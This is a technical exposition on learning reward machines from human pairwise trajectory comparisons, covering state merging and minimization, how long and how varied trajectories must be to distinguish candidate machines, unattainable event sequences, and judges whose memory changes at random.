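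*On the Finiteness Problem for Automaton (Semi)groups* (2011) states the general condition for merging states. A grouping of states is a congruence if, for each event, all states in a group give the same reward and move to the same group. Merging the states within each group of a congruence doesn't change any return. In the trivial congruence, every state is its own group. Refinement computes the coarsest congruence, which merges as many states as possible.

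Refinement also lets us compare two fitted models, such as a reward machine with five states and another with eight. We delete unreachable states from both, merge equivalent states, and see whether the results are the same apart from the states' names. Comparing the machines' returns word by word would never end, because there are infinitely many words. The paper on Moore's algorithm mentions this use for sets of words, which are equal exactly when their minimal machines are the same up to renaming.

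### Counting and removing the names

If we reserve one of n labels for the start state of a minimal machine with n states, we can assign the other n − 1 labels in (n − 1)! ways. The two-state key-and-door machine has only one naming, because the start state is A and the other must be B. The machine for an agent that can carry three keys has six, and a machine with ten states has 362,880.

The count is exact because no two of these namings give the same table of rewards and moves. If two did, some renaming would change the label of a state u but leave the table unchanged. Some word leads from the start to u, and following it through the same table from the same start must end at the same label, so the label of u cannot have changed.

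Naming each state after the first word that reaches it, with words ordered by length and then alphabetically, removes all the ambiguity. Rahmani and Fu (2025) define this word in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* and use it to prove that, given suitable comparisons, their method learns the right machine up to renaming. Their machines rank words by the state each one ends in and have no returns, but the naming rule still applies because it depends only on which state each word reaches. In one of their examples, the states numbered 00, 10, 01 and 11 would be named ε, a, b and ab.

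To apply the rule, we name the start state ε and follow each event from it in alphabetical order. Whenever an event leads to an unnamed state, we name that state by adding the event to the name of the state we followed it from. We then do the same from each newly named state, in the order they were named. In the key-and-door machine, d leads back to the start and k leads to a new state, so the names are ε and k. For the door that needs two keys, they are ε, k and kk. Renaming a machine's states doesn't change which words lead to the same state, so every minimal machine for a given set of returns gets the same names and therefore the same table.

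The learner therefore loses nothing through renaming when the memory follows fixed rules. But people still have to interpret the names. The state k contains kk, dk and kdk as well as k, and the reader of the table has to see that these are all histories in which the agent has a key. The names also depend on the order in which the events are listed. If an agent can become eligible for a reward by fetching either coffee or tea, the state it reaches is called "coffee" if coffee is listed first and "tea" if tea is. Anyone comparing two machines by their tables has to use the same order for both.

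### What merging loses

Merging discards distinctions that do not affect returns. Corazza and colleagues use a mining task in which an agent has to find equipment, collect gold or platinum, and then take the ore to a market, while avoiding traps. Without noise in the prices, their machine has five states and gives a reward of 1 for delivering gold and 1.1 for delivering platinum. If the reward for platinum fell to 1, the states "carrying platinum" and "carrying gold" would have the same reward row and the same successors, so refinement would merge them. An observer could still see which ore the agent was carrying, but no comparison of trajectories could reveal it because no return would depend on it.

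The number of states in the minimal machine therefore describes the reward, and it can differ greatly from the number of things a person remembers. A judge who keeps track of whether the number of openings is even or odd has a memory like the four-state even-or-odd machine. The comparisons would still lead to the two-state machine, and one would have to ask the judge about the rest of that memory.

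The number of states can also make a simple memory look complicated. Suppose a judge gives 1 for the first a, 0.9 for the second, and so on down to 0.1 for the tenth and nothing after that. The judge only needs to keep a tally, but the minimal machine has eleven states, one for each number of a's from zero to ten. A judge with eleven unrelated moods, each with its own rewards, could also need eleven states. The number of states would not distinguish the two judges, but the transition table would, because the tally's states form a single line.

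Deleting unreachable states loses a different kind of information. A judge might value doors differently when angry, but if the judge always starts calm and no event in the list causes anger, the angry state is unreachable and the minimal machine has no row for it.

Whether two states merge depends on which events the machine covers. In the mining task with equal prices, suppose the designers later add a jeweller who buys only platinum. Reaching the jeweller now earns a reward if the agent carries platinum but not if it carries gold, so the merged state has to split again. The old comparisons don't show how to split it, and a learner that kept only the machine has no record of which histories led to which ore. If it also kept the original words, it can at least tell which of them ended with platinum.

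The number of states also depends on very small differences in reward. If a judge gives 1.01 for opening the door after picking up a second key, and 1 otherwise, B1 and B2 are different states and the minimal machine has three. The judge would then prefer kkd to kd in 50.25% of comparisons instead of 50%, and detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 160,000 judgments. A learner with fewer judgments would reasonably report two states, and the two-state machine would predict the judge's choice probabilities almost perfectly.

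Estimation errors can have the opposite effect, splitting one state into several. If the estimated reward for the door is 0.97 after k and 1.04 after kk, a learner that merges only exactly equal rows will keep the two states apart, and it will keep adding states as it sees more histories. Corazza and colleagues describe this problem for agents that observe noisy rewards directly. When earlier methods treat the noise as real, either no machine fits the data or the learned machine "explodes in size". Their own method accepts an observed reward if it lies within a known distance of the machine's expected reward. This requires assuming that the noise is never large enough to hide the difference between two rewards with different averages.

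The number of states also depends on whether rewards belong to events, as in a Mealy machine, or to states, as in a Moore machine. Hsiung and colleagues learn Moore machines and convert them into reward machines. In a Moore machine for the key-and-door rewards, each state outputs the reward for the event that has just happened. An agent without a key may have just opened a door, for a reward of 1, or may lack a key for some other reason, for a reward of 0. These two cases need separate states because their outputs differ, even though every later event gives the same reward from either one. With the "key held" state, the Moore machine has three states, while the Mealy machine has two. Published state counts are comparable only if they use the same form.

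## Which trajectory lengths and endings are needed?

The returns of all words determine the minimal machine up to the names of its states, but people can judge only finitely many trajectories, each of finite length. If these trajectories stop too early, or all stop at the same point in the task, comparing them may not reveal part of the memory.

### How long is long enough?

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for every tenth delivery and 0 for the others. A machine that models this judge needs ten memory states, arranged in a ring, to count the deliveries. Every trajectory with fewer than ten deliveries has a return of 0, so a one-state machine that always gives 0 fits those trajectories equally well. More generally, trajectories with fewer than n events can't distinguish a machine that rewards every n-th event from one that always gives 0. However long the trajectories people are willing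 to watch, a large enough ring would go undetected, so the learner has to assume a limit on the number of states.

With such a limit, a fixed length is enough. If two machines with at most n states each give the same return to every word of up to 2n − 1 events, they give the same return to all longer words too.

To prove this, put the states of both machines in one list, which has at most 2n entries, and run partition refinement on it. Refining n states takes at most n − 2 rounds that split a group, so refining 2n states takes at most 2n − 2. The first grouping compares states on single events and each round adds one event, so the final groups account for all continuations of up to 2n − 1 events. Longer continuations cannot separate states that are still together.

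If two machines have equal returns on all words of up to 2n − 1 events, they also give equal rewards at each step of those words, so those words do not separate their start states. No continuation of any length can then separate the start states.

A shorter length would not be enough. Suppose the door that needs two keys, whose machine has three states, comes in two versions. Opening the door uses up both keys in one version and only one key in the other. The two versions give the same return to every word of up to four events. They first differ on kkdkd, which has 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 events. This word returns 1 if the door uses up both keys, because the agent has only one key at the second attempt. It returns 2 if the door uses up one, because the agent has two keys again.

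The same thing can happen for any n ≥ 2, even with a single kind of event. Suppose two n-state machines both give their first reward on event n. One then returns to its start state and gives its next reward on event 2n. The other goes to the state after the start and gives its next reward on event 2n − 1, so no word shorter than 2n − 1 events distinguishes them.

There are 62 words of one to five events over k and d, and about a million of up to 19 events, the length needed for ten states. A learner that already has two candidate machines needs far fewer words. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) collects the results behind this. A weighted automaton computes a word's value by multiplying one matrix per event between a start vector and an end vector. If two weighted automata with n₁ and n₂ states differ, they give different values to some word of at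 most n₁ + n₂ − 1 events.

Applying that theorem directly to returns gives a slightly worse bound, because each machine needs an extra state to hold the running total. We can get the better bound by representing each word as a vector with a 1 for the first machine's current state, a −1 for the second machine's current state, and a last entry for the difference between the two returns so far. The vector has 2n + 1 entries, but the first 2n always sum to zero, so at most 2n of these vectors can be linearly independent.

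Kiefer's procedure starts from the empty word, adds one event at a time, and keeps a word only if its vector is not a linear combination of the vectors of the words already kept. It keeps at most 2n words, none longer than 2n − 1 events. If the machines agree on these words, they agree on all words. For the two versions of the two-key door, the procedure keeps six words: ε, k, kk, kkd, kkdk and kkdkd. The machines agree on the first five and differ on the last.

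### Reaching a state and exposing it

In a minimal machine with n states, trajectories of at most 2n − 1 events are enough to test any transition. It takes at most n − 1 events to reach the state where the transition starts, one event to take the transition, and at most n − 1 events to find out where it led, because refinement separates any two states with continuations of that length. In kkdkd, the events kk reach the state "two keys", d opens the door, and kd shows how many keys are left.

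A trajectory that reaches a state and stops there may reveal nothing about that state. For example, an agent that picks up a key and never approaches a door stays in the state "key held", but the words k, kk and kkk all have return 0, as they would if the person cared about nothing.

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example in which memory affects what the agent observes instead of what it earns. The agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then either wait or run to the end of a corridor. In one model the environment remembers the cue and shows it again at the end. The rival model has no memory and shows left or right at random. If the agent always waits, it reaches each of the two memory states half the time. But Murjani and Patel prove that such data never change the odds between the models, because both give the agent's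 records the same probability however long it waits.

A trajectory that distinguishes the two models may be possible but rare. In the two-key example, kkdkd is the only one of the 62 words on which the two versions differ. Murjani and Patel measured the effect in corridors of increasing length, where only one sequence of actions exposes the difference. An agent choosing between two actions at random finds that sequence with a probability that roughly halves with each extra room. With eight rooms, five random trajectories typically changed the odds between the two models by a factor of about 1.1, while five trajectories designed to reach the end changed them by a factor of about 1,000.

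An environment can also make the necessary words longer. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers a machine from how likely an agent is to take each action after each history, without using any observed rewards. In one task, the agent patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D, and the shortest word leading to the fourth memory state is ABC. Adding a hallway H between the rooms lengthens that word to AHBHC. The method recovered the machine up to renaming in both cases, using histories of up to six events for the rooms alone and up to nine with the hallway.

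Their theorem guarantees success only at a much greater length, the number of environment states times the square of the limit on memory states. For the patrol task without the hallway, that is 16 × 4² = 256. The proof tracks the environment state together with the memory states of two machines. Any longer trajectory must repeat a combination of these states, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter trajectory that ends in the same combination as the original.

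Other guarantees are even looser. Corazza and colleagues prove that, for agents that observe noisy rewards, an episode length of 2^(s+1) × (n + 1) − 1 is enough to expose a structural error in the learned machine, where s is the number of environment states and n the number of memory states. With 16 environment states and 4 memory states, that is 655,359 steps. These lengths are sufficient but not necessary, and the patrol experiments suggest that simple tasks need far shorter episodes.

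### What equal-length comparisons hide

The 2n − 1 bound assumes that the learner knows the returns of words of every length up to 2n − 1. If people only compare trajectories of equal length, the returns at each length include their own unknown constant, and the learner may not be able to tell how many memory states there are.

Suppose one judge gives 1 for every door and 0 for every key, whatever came before. A second judge does the same but adds 1 on every even step. The first judge needs one memory state. The second needs two, to track whether the number of events so far is even or odd:

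| Memory state | Event k | Event d |
|---|---|---|
| Even number so far (start) | pays 0, moves to odd | pays 1, moves to odd |
| Odd number so far | pays 1, moves to even | pays 2, moves to even |

The two rows of rewards differ, so the states can't merge. But on a word of length T, the second judge's bonuses add up to T/2, rounded down, whatever the events are. The bonuses therefore cancel in any comparison between words of the same length, and no number of such comparisons would reveal the second state. For example, both judges prefer dd to kd 73% of the time, because the returns are 2 and 1 for the first judge and 3 and 2 for the second.

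The same bonus added to the original key-and-door machine would double its states from two to four. A learner that reports the smallest machine that fits the comparisons would leave the bonus out. That is a reasonable convention, but the data don't favor the smaller machine over the larger one, and the two models rank trajectories of different lengths differently.

A few comparisons across lengths fix this. If people compare the empty word with one word of each length from 1 to 2n − 1, and compare words of equal length as before, the learner can find the return of every word up to the required length. With at most two memory states, this means three extra comparisons, for example ε with k, kk and kkk. Comparing ε with kk already exposes the bonus, because kk returns 0 for the first judge, who chooses it over ε 50% of the time, and 1 for the second, who chooses it 73% of the time.

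### What endings hide

Suppose an episode ends only when the agent has no key left, perhaps because the agent has to hand in any unused key before leaving and people don't judge unfinished episodes. One person gives a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key. Another gives 1 for picking up a key when the agent has none, and nothing for opening the door.

| Word | Key held at the end? | Return if opening pays | Return if pickup pays |
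|---|---|---|---|
| kd | no | 1 | 1 |
| kkd | no | 1 | 1 |
| kdkd | no | 2 | 2 |
| dk | yes | 0 | 1 |
| kdk | yes | 1 | 2 |

The two people assign equal returns to a trajectory whenever the agent has used the key by the end, because every rewarded pickup is then followed by an opening. Only a trajectory that ends while the agent is holding the key can distinguish them. If they compare kd with dk, the first person prefers kd 73% of the time and the second is indifferent.

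This is one case of a general way to move reward around a machine. Give each memory state u a number φ(u), called its potential, and change the rewards to

$$\rho'(u,e)=\rho(u,e)+\varphi(\delta(u,e))-\varphi(u).$$

Each event now also pays the potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Along a word, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and the last remain:

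$$G'(w)=G(w)+\varphi(u_T)-\varphi(u_0),$$

where u₀ is the start state and u_T is the state after the last event. With φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = 1, the machine that pays for opening the door becomes the machine that pays for picking up the key. If all the compared trajectories end in the same memory state, the change adds the same constant to every return, and comparisons cannot detect it.

Researchers often make this kind of change on purpose, to give an agent some reward before it finishes a task. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute a potential for each memory state by treating the reward machine itself as a small decision problem. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* assigns higher potentials to states closer to the goal, and extends them to an agent that is unsure which memory state it is in. The usual formula multiplies the potential of the next state by the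 discount rate, which matters if the judge adds up the rewards without discounting them. With a discount rate of 0.9 and the potentials above, kd would return 0.9 and kkd 0.8, so comparisons of finished trajectories could reveal the change, though they could not with a discount rate of 1.

If the learner already knows the states and the rule δ, and every state can be reached and can lead to the final state, then shifting reward in this way is the only remaining ambiguity. Suppose two sets of rewards give the same returns, up to a constant, for all words that end in the final state. Let φ(u) be the sum of the differences between the two sets of rewards along a word that leads to state u. Every word that leads to u gives the same sum, because we can extend any two such words with the same continuation to the final state, and the totals are then equal. The difference between the two rewards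 for any event is therefore φ of the state it leads to minus φ of the state it leaves, which is the formula above.

For a machine with n states, this leaves n − 1 unknown numbers. Each comparison that includes a word ending in a new memory state determines one of them. The key-and-door machine has only one unknown number, and comparing k with ε determines it.

If the learner doesn't know the states, more can be lost. Consider a person who gives 1 for picking up the key and takes 1 away when the agent uses it:

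| Memory state | Event k | Event d |
|---|---|---|
| A (no key; start) | pays 1, moves to B | pays 0, stays in A |
| B (key held) | pays 0, stays in B | pays −1, moves to A |

This person likes the agent to have a key, and the machine needs both states. But every word that ends without a key returns 0, and finished trajectories all end that way, so this person's answers about them are the same as those of someone who doesn't care about anything. The smallest machine that fits those answers has one state. The argument that returns determine the minimal machine doesn't apply here, because it relies on the return of every word, including unfinished ones such as k.

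Finished words can still reveal some of the memory. For the person who gives 1 for opening the door, the finished words d, kd and kkd return 0, 1 and 1. A one-state machine that matches the first two returns must give 0 for d and 1 for k, so it would return 2 for kkd instead of 1.

### An exact test for two machines

The learner can find out before collecting any data whether comparisons between words of length T could distinguish two candidate machines. Let D(w) = G₁(w) − G₂(w) be the difference between the two machines' returns for the word w. The machines predict the same answer for a pair w and v if G₁(w) − G₁(v) = G₂(w) − G₂(v), that is, if D(w) = D(v). They are therefore indistinguishable at length T exactly when D has the same value for every word of that length, which means that its largest and smallest values are equal.

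There is no need to list the words. We can run both machines together and keep track of the pair of memory states (p, q) that they are in. For each pair, we record the largest value of D over all words of length t that lead there, and call it h_t(p, q). At the start, h₀ is 0 for the pair of start states, and no other pair is reachable. Each further event then gives

$$h_{t+1}(p',q')=\max\bigl[h_t(p,q)+\rho_1(p,e)-\rho_2(q,e)\bigr],$$

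where the maximum is over all reachable pairs (p, q) and events e that lead to (p′, q′). Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the smallest value. After T events, we take the largest and smallest values over all the pairs. This method, which solves a problem by extending the solutions of shorter ones, is called dynamic programming.

For machines with n₁ and n₂ states and m kinds of event, each of the two calculations takes at most T × n₁ × n₂ × m updates. With ten states in each machine, five kinds of event and 20 steps, that is 10,000 updates, or 20,000 for both. There are about 95 trillion words of that length.

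This table applies the test to the two versions of the two-key door. The first state in each pair belongs to the version that uses up both keys, and the second to the version that uses up one. Entries give the range of D, and a dash means no word of that length leads to the pair. The other four pairs are unreachable.

| Events so far | None, none | One, one | Two, two | None, one | One, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
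| 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At lengths up to four, the largest and smallest values are both 0, so the machines are indistinguishable. The value −1 appears at length five, when the agent reaches the door while the first machine is in "one key" and the second is in "two keys", because only the second machine then gives a reward.

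The test also shows which comparison to make. If we record the event that produced each largest and smallest value, we can trace back a word for each. The machines disagree most about the comparison between these two words. In this example we could compare kkdkd with kkddd. The first machine returns 1 for both and predicts a tie, while the second returns 2 and 1 and predicts that people will prefer kkdkd 73% of the time.

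When the learner has estimated the rewards from data, the largest and smallest values will almost never be exactly equal. Murjani and Patel deal with the same problem in their test by treating small differences as zero. Here the gap between the two values is the largest difference between the log-odds that the machines predict for any pair of words. The predicted probabilities can differ by at most a quarter of that gap. If the gap is 0.04, they differ by at most one percentage point, and distinguishing the machines would take tens of thousands of judgments.

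Murjani and Patel's test is simpler because it looks for the first step at which two models predict different observations, regardless of trajectory length. The same approach would work for rewards if the learner could compare every word with ε. When people only compare whole trajectories of one length, later rewards can cancel a difference at one step, so the test has to track total reward to the end.

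For this reason, two judges can differ on short trajectories but agree on longer ones. Suppose one judge gives 1 if the first event is a key and takes it back at the next event, whatever that is. If the other judge never gives anything, D ranges from 0 to 1 over one-event words and is 0 for all longer words. Researchers who compare only trajectories of length 20 would never see the difference, so the test should cover each length that people will compare. One run of the calculation up to length T also covers every shorter length.

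To account for endings, the test can include only the pairs of memory states in which a trajectory is allowed to stop. Suppose one person pays for opening the door and another pays for picking up the key. Their two machines are always in the same state, and D is 0 in state A and −1 in state B. If trajectories can end anywhere, D ranges from −1 to 0 at every length of at least one event, so the machines are distinguishable. If trajectories have to end without a key, D can only be 0, so they are not.

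## What if some event sequences never occur in the data?

So far, people could compare any words up to a given length, apart from limits on where a trajectory ends. Many environments can produce far fewer words. For example, a robot can't unload a van before the van arrives. A word is attainable if some trajectory in the environment produces it. People who only compare trajectories from that environment never judge an unattainable word, however many comparisons they make.

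The proof that returns determine the minimal machine relied on the return of every word. If the learner knows only the returns of attainable words, several smallest machines may fit them and assign different returns to the other words.

### A lever that starts out locked

Suppose a robot can press a green button (event a), press a red button (event b) or pull a lever (event c). The person judging the robot gives nothing for pressing buttons. Pulling the lever is worth 1 if the robot last pressed green and 0 if it last pressed red. The lever stays locked until the robot has pressed a button, so c never comes first. If it did, the person would give 0.5. This person's machine has three memory states:

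| Memory state | Event a | Event b | Event c |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (no button yet; start) | pays 0, moves to A | pays 0, moves to B | would pay 0.5 and stay in S |
| A (green last) | pays 0, stays in A | pays 0, moves to B | pays 1, stays in A |
| B (red last) | pays 0, moves to A | pays 0, stays in B | pays 0, stays in B |

The attainable words are the empty word ε and every word that begins with a or b. Suppose people compare all of these words, so that the learner knows every attainable return. A model with one memory state can't fit these returns, because a and b both return 0, but ac returns 1 and bc returns 0.

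Two states are enough, because we can delete S and start the machine in A. The first event is always a button press, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to the same state from A as from S, so no attainable return changes. Starting in B works for the same reason.

No other two-state machine fits. The machine must be in different states after a and after b, because c then earns different rewards, so these are its two states. The words aac, abc, acc, bac, bbc and bcc determine where each event leads from each state, leaving only the start state undetermined. The two possible machines share a table, but neither is a renaming of the other, because one predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the lever first and the other predicts 0.

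Both predictions are wrong. A three-state machine could predict any number for that pull and still fit, so the data don't favour 0.5 over 7. A learner that always chooses the smallest machine will predict 0 or 1.

The Myhill–Nerode argument fails here because the learner can compare two histories only on continuations that are attainable after both. For ε and a, these are the continuations that begin with a button press. They add the same amounts after either history, so ε is compatible with a, and likewise with b. But a and b are not compatible, since c adds 1 after a and 0 after b. Compatibility therefore doesn't sort the histories into classes, and the learner has to choose whether to group ε with a or with b.

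### When the lever comes unlocked

Now suppose the robot moves to a room where the lever is unlocked from the start, and it has ten steps.

| Word | Person's return | Machine starting in A | Machine starting in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ten times | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| a, then c nine times | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| b, then c nine times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that plans with the first machine pulls the lever ten times, expecting a return of 10 but earning 5. If it plans with the second machine, it presses green first and earns 9, the best possible return. But the second machine can do worse in a room with no green button, where it predicts a return of 0 whatever the robot does. The robot then has no reason to pull the lever and may miss the best possible return of 5, which it would earn by planning with the first machine.

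In the new room, people can compare c with ε. The person prefers c 62% of the time, while the two machines predict 73% and 50%. About 80 judgments are enough to put each prediction two standard errors away from 62%. The learner also has to find out which state c leads to from the start state. The word cc returns 1 if the machine stays in S, 1.5 if c leads to A, and 0.5 if c leads to B. With these returns added, the smallest machine that fits has three states and is unique up to renaming the states.

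Xu and colleagues also require the smallest machine that fits the data, which they describe as a form of Occam's razor. They prove that their agent converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. This result doesn't conflict with the lever example, because their agent keeps acting in the environment that produced its data, where a wrong prediction about an unattainable word does no harm.

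A more cautious learner could group two histories only if the same continuations are attainable after both and each continuation adds the same amount after either history. This relation does sort histories into classes, and it gives a single machine up to renaming of the states. For the lever, that machine has states S, A and B, with no entry for c in state S.

The disadvantage of the cautious machine is that it describes the environment as well as the person. If the lever unlocked only after two button presses, the machine would need four states: no presses, one press, two or more presses with green last, and two or more with red last. The first two differ only in how soon the lever unlocks, which the person doesn't care about. The machine can also have too few states, because it groups together histories that the person would treat differently only in response to events that never happen.

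### Tables with blank entries

Circuit designers worked on this problem decades before anyone learned reward machines. They call a table of transitions and outputs with missing entries an incompletely specified machine. The table for the lever example is one, because it has a blank for c in state S. If c gives reward 1 and the machine stays in S, S merges with A. If c gives reward 0 and the machine stays in S, S merges with B. With any other reward, all three states remain separate.

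Mealy's *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* has a section on blank entries and the uniqueness of reduction. Ginsburg's *A Synthesis Technique for Minimal State Sequential Machines* (1959) gives a method that always finds a smallest machine for a finite set of input and output sequences. More than one smallest machine can satisfy an incomplete machine, and Elgot and Rutledge later asked which properties of the incomplete machine carry over to some, or to all, of them.

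The closest match to reward learning is *The Simplification of Sequential Machines with Input Restrictions* (Kim and Newborn, 1972). It simplifies a machine that receives its input from a second machine, so sequences that the second machine can't generate never occur. In reward learning, the environment corresponds to the second machine.

Filling in blanks does not find every smallest machine. Suppose the robot's room also has a reset switch (event r), which gives no reward, returns the person's memory to S and locks the lever until the next button press. Filling the blank for c in S still gives only two smallest machines, one that merges S with A and one that merges it with B. But a two-state machine can start in either state, and r can lead from each state to either one. All eight combinations fit the data, because the robot always presses a button before it can pull the lever again. In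 one of them r does nothing, so a pull straight after the reset would give the same reward as a pull just before it. This machine represents S by A in some histories and by B in others, which is called state splitting.

Sometimes even the smallest machine has a reward entry that no attainable word uses. In the building where an agent can never find a second key before using the first, no attainable word contains k while the agent holds a key. Any reward for k in that state fits the data, so there are infinitely many smallest machines.

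An entry can also be partly open. In *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022), an incompletely specified machine may allow a set of outputs for an entry. Estimated rewards are similar, since the data narrow each one to a range. Suppose the learner knows that the reward for opening the door is between 0.84 and 0.96 after one history, between 0.94 and 1.06 after a second, and between 1.04 and 1.16 after a third. The second history could share a memory state with either of the others, but the first and third could not share one. The learner then faces the same choice as with the lever, even if every word is attainable.

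### Why the smallest machine is hard to find

Partition refinement quickly finds the smallest version of a complete machine, but the problem is much harder when the machine has blanks. In *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines*, Pfleeger (1973) proved that deciding whether a machine with k states is possible is NP-complete, both for filling in blanks and for state splitting. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give efficient algorithms for all of them.

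*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) describes a reduction by Zhang (2020) that shows where the difficulty comes from. The paper describes it for machines that accept or reject words, but it also works for rewards. Suppose an agent enters one of several rooms and then takes a test. Each test is open only to agents from two particular rooms, and gives a reward of 1 after one of them and 0 after the other. Two rooms must lead to different memory states if they share a test, but can lead to the same one otherwise.

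If we draw the rooms as points and join each pair that shares a test, finding the smallest machine means colouring the points with as few colours as possible so that joined points differ. This is graph colouring, a standard NP-complete problem. There can be more than one smallest machine. For example, if five rooms form a ring and each shares a test only with its two neighbours, the machine needs three states, and there are five ways to divide the rooms among them.

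Dumitru and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the learner sees only one run, with two kinds of event and one of two outputs recorded at each step. Their result covers Mealy machines and therefore reward machines. If people compared every prefix of one long trajectory with ε, the exact choice probabilities would determine the reward at each step, and the learner would face this same problem.

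With several runs, no efficient method can guarantee a machine whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest, unless P = NP. Dumitru and colleagues leave open whether this also holds for a single run.

These are worst cases, and the lever example is easy to solve by hand. Restrictions with a simple structure can make the problem easier. *Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow* (1962) describes the general procedures of its time as impractical for computers, but gives more efficient ones for tables whose blanks all come from limits on how the inputs can change.

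### Sequences that the agent never tries

A word can also be missing because the agent never tried it. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The records include the route and the late deliveries, but they can't show whether lateness persists into the next period, because the planner never uses the route then. Sending one shipment on the route straight after a late delivery would test this.

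Murjani and Patel study regular decision processes, in which the next observation depends on the history through the state of a finite automaton. The memory belongs to the environment, not to a person. Two such models are equivalent relative to a policy if they give the same probability to the observations in every history the policy can produce. A Bayesian learner multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of these probabilities. For equivalent models this ratio is always 1, so data from that policy never changes the odds.

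Some event sequences may never occur in the data even if the policy visits every memory state, as the example with the left or right cue showed. In that example, the informative history is to wait and see left, then run and see right. Given those actions, the observations have probability 0 if the environment remembers the cue and 1/4 if it doesn't, but an agent that never runs won't produce this history.

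Murjani and Patel's test for equivalence runs both models side by side, like the test for words of a fixed length. The two models differ at a pair of states for a given action if they give different probabilities for what the agent will observe after taking it. The models are equivalent relative to the policy exactly when the policy has no chance of reaching such a pair and taking that action there. This is because both models give a history the same probability until the first difference, where they multiply it by different numbers for at least one observation.

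A finite automaton can recognise the histories that reach a disagreeing pair, but in general no finite automaton can recognise the histories to which the models assign different probabilities. The probability of a history is a product, and different factors can give the same product, as 1/2 × 2/3 and 1/3 × 1 do.

The resulting check begins at the two start states and visits each reachable pair once. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of pairs times the number of actions times the number of observations, regardless of trajectory length. If it finds a disagreeing pair, it returns the pair and the action, which together describe the missing experiment. Murjani and Patel tested it on 3,700 pairs of models, 1,200 of them built to be equivalent, and it always agreed with a search through every history up to a fixed length. It took 4.65 seconds to establish that two models with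 about a million reachable pairs were equivalent.

They also used four small simulated environments: the cue example, a slot machine whose payoff probabilities rotate after every win, a slot machine where a secret sequence of arms unlocks a higher payoff, and a maze in which the agent's orientation rotates every three moves. In each, the policy that collected the data never took one of the available actions, and the check showed that the data could not separate the two candidate models. When the agent sometimes took the missing action, the data strongly favoured the true model.

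Cipollone and colleagues (2023) proved that their algorithm can learn such processes from recorded data if the policy distinguishes every pair of memory states that can occur at the same step. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption fails in three of the four environments. It holds in the maze only because the agent never moves, so it reaches a single state at each step and there is no pair to distinguish. Changing the policy based on the check made the assumption hold in the other three environments and created pairs to distinguish in the maze.

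Taking the missing action more often is not always better. The secret sequence is the second arm followed by the third, and the original policy never pulls the third. If the agent pulls the third arm with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4, it has a 1/8 chance of producing an informative three-step history. If it always pulls the third arm, the chance is 0 because it never pulls the second.

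### From recorded observations to comparisons

If two reward machines predict the same probability for every comparison that people make, people's judgments do not change the odds between the machines.

The search through pairs still works in part. The two smallest lever machines begin in the pair (A, B). Pressing green leads to (A, A) and pressing red leads to (B, B), and from then on the machines agree about everything. They disagree about c in the pair (A, B), but the lever is locked there, so the search finds no difference that could appear in the data. If the lever is unlocked, the search immediately returns c as the missing experiment.

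The basic check assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history, which isn't true when a lever can be locked. Murjani and Patel handle such cases by running a third automaton alongside the two models to track which actions are possible. For the lever, this automaton needs only two states, locked and unlocked, so it at most doubles the work.

The main difference is that their agent records an observation, which can include the reward, at every step, whereas a disagreement at one step can cancel out when people compare total returns. Suppose the robot has to pull the lever exactly once before the buttons work. The pair (A, B) is reachable and the machines disagree about the pull, so by their check, the data could separate them. But every nonempty word returns exactly 1 more under the first machine than under the second, so if people compare only nonempty trajectories,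 their answers can't distinguish the two machines from each other or from the person's own machine. The test for words of a fixed length avoids this mistake.

The evidence also comes from a different source. In a regular decision process, the evidence is what the agent sees after running down the corridor. When the memory is in the person, the robot's record of states and actions is the same whichever reward machine is correct, so sending the robot to pull the lever first isn't enough to tell the machines apart. Someone also has to compare the new trajectory with another, and the two machines must predict different probabilities for the result.

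Finally, the check needs two models to compare. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether data identify one model within a whole class. In the lever example, comparing the two smallest machines is enough to suggest pulling the lever first. People's judgments of that pull would then show that both machines are wrong. A learner that had found only one of them could not have made this comparison.

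## What does one judgment per pair reveal when the memory changes at random?

In the models so far, the same events always leave the judge's memory in the same state. But a person's mood can change for reasons that don't appear in the trajectory, and someone in a good mood may reward an action they would ignore in a bad mood. The same sequence of events can then earn different returns.

Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues describe reward machines of this kind in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (2021). The rule δ gives a probability for each possible next state. In their example, an agent fetches coffee and earns 1 for delivering it to an office, but one time in ten the coffee machine makes weak coffee, which the office rejects, so the agent earns 0. Fetching good coffee and fetching weak coffee are the same event, and only the memory state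 afterwards differs. Their learner receives the reward for every delivery, so it can count the rejections, which a learner given only comparisons cannot do.

### Internal states and their generator

Kausik and colleagues give a general framework for judges whose internal state can change at random. The agent's world is an ordinary Markov decision process that everyone can observe. The judge's internal state might be amusement or frustration at a text, or a level of confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent answer. A rule called the internal state generator draws each new internal state at random, with probabilities that can depend on all earlier world states, actions and internal states. The reward at a step depends on the world state, the action and the internal state.

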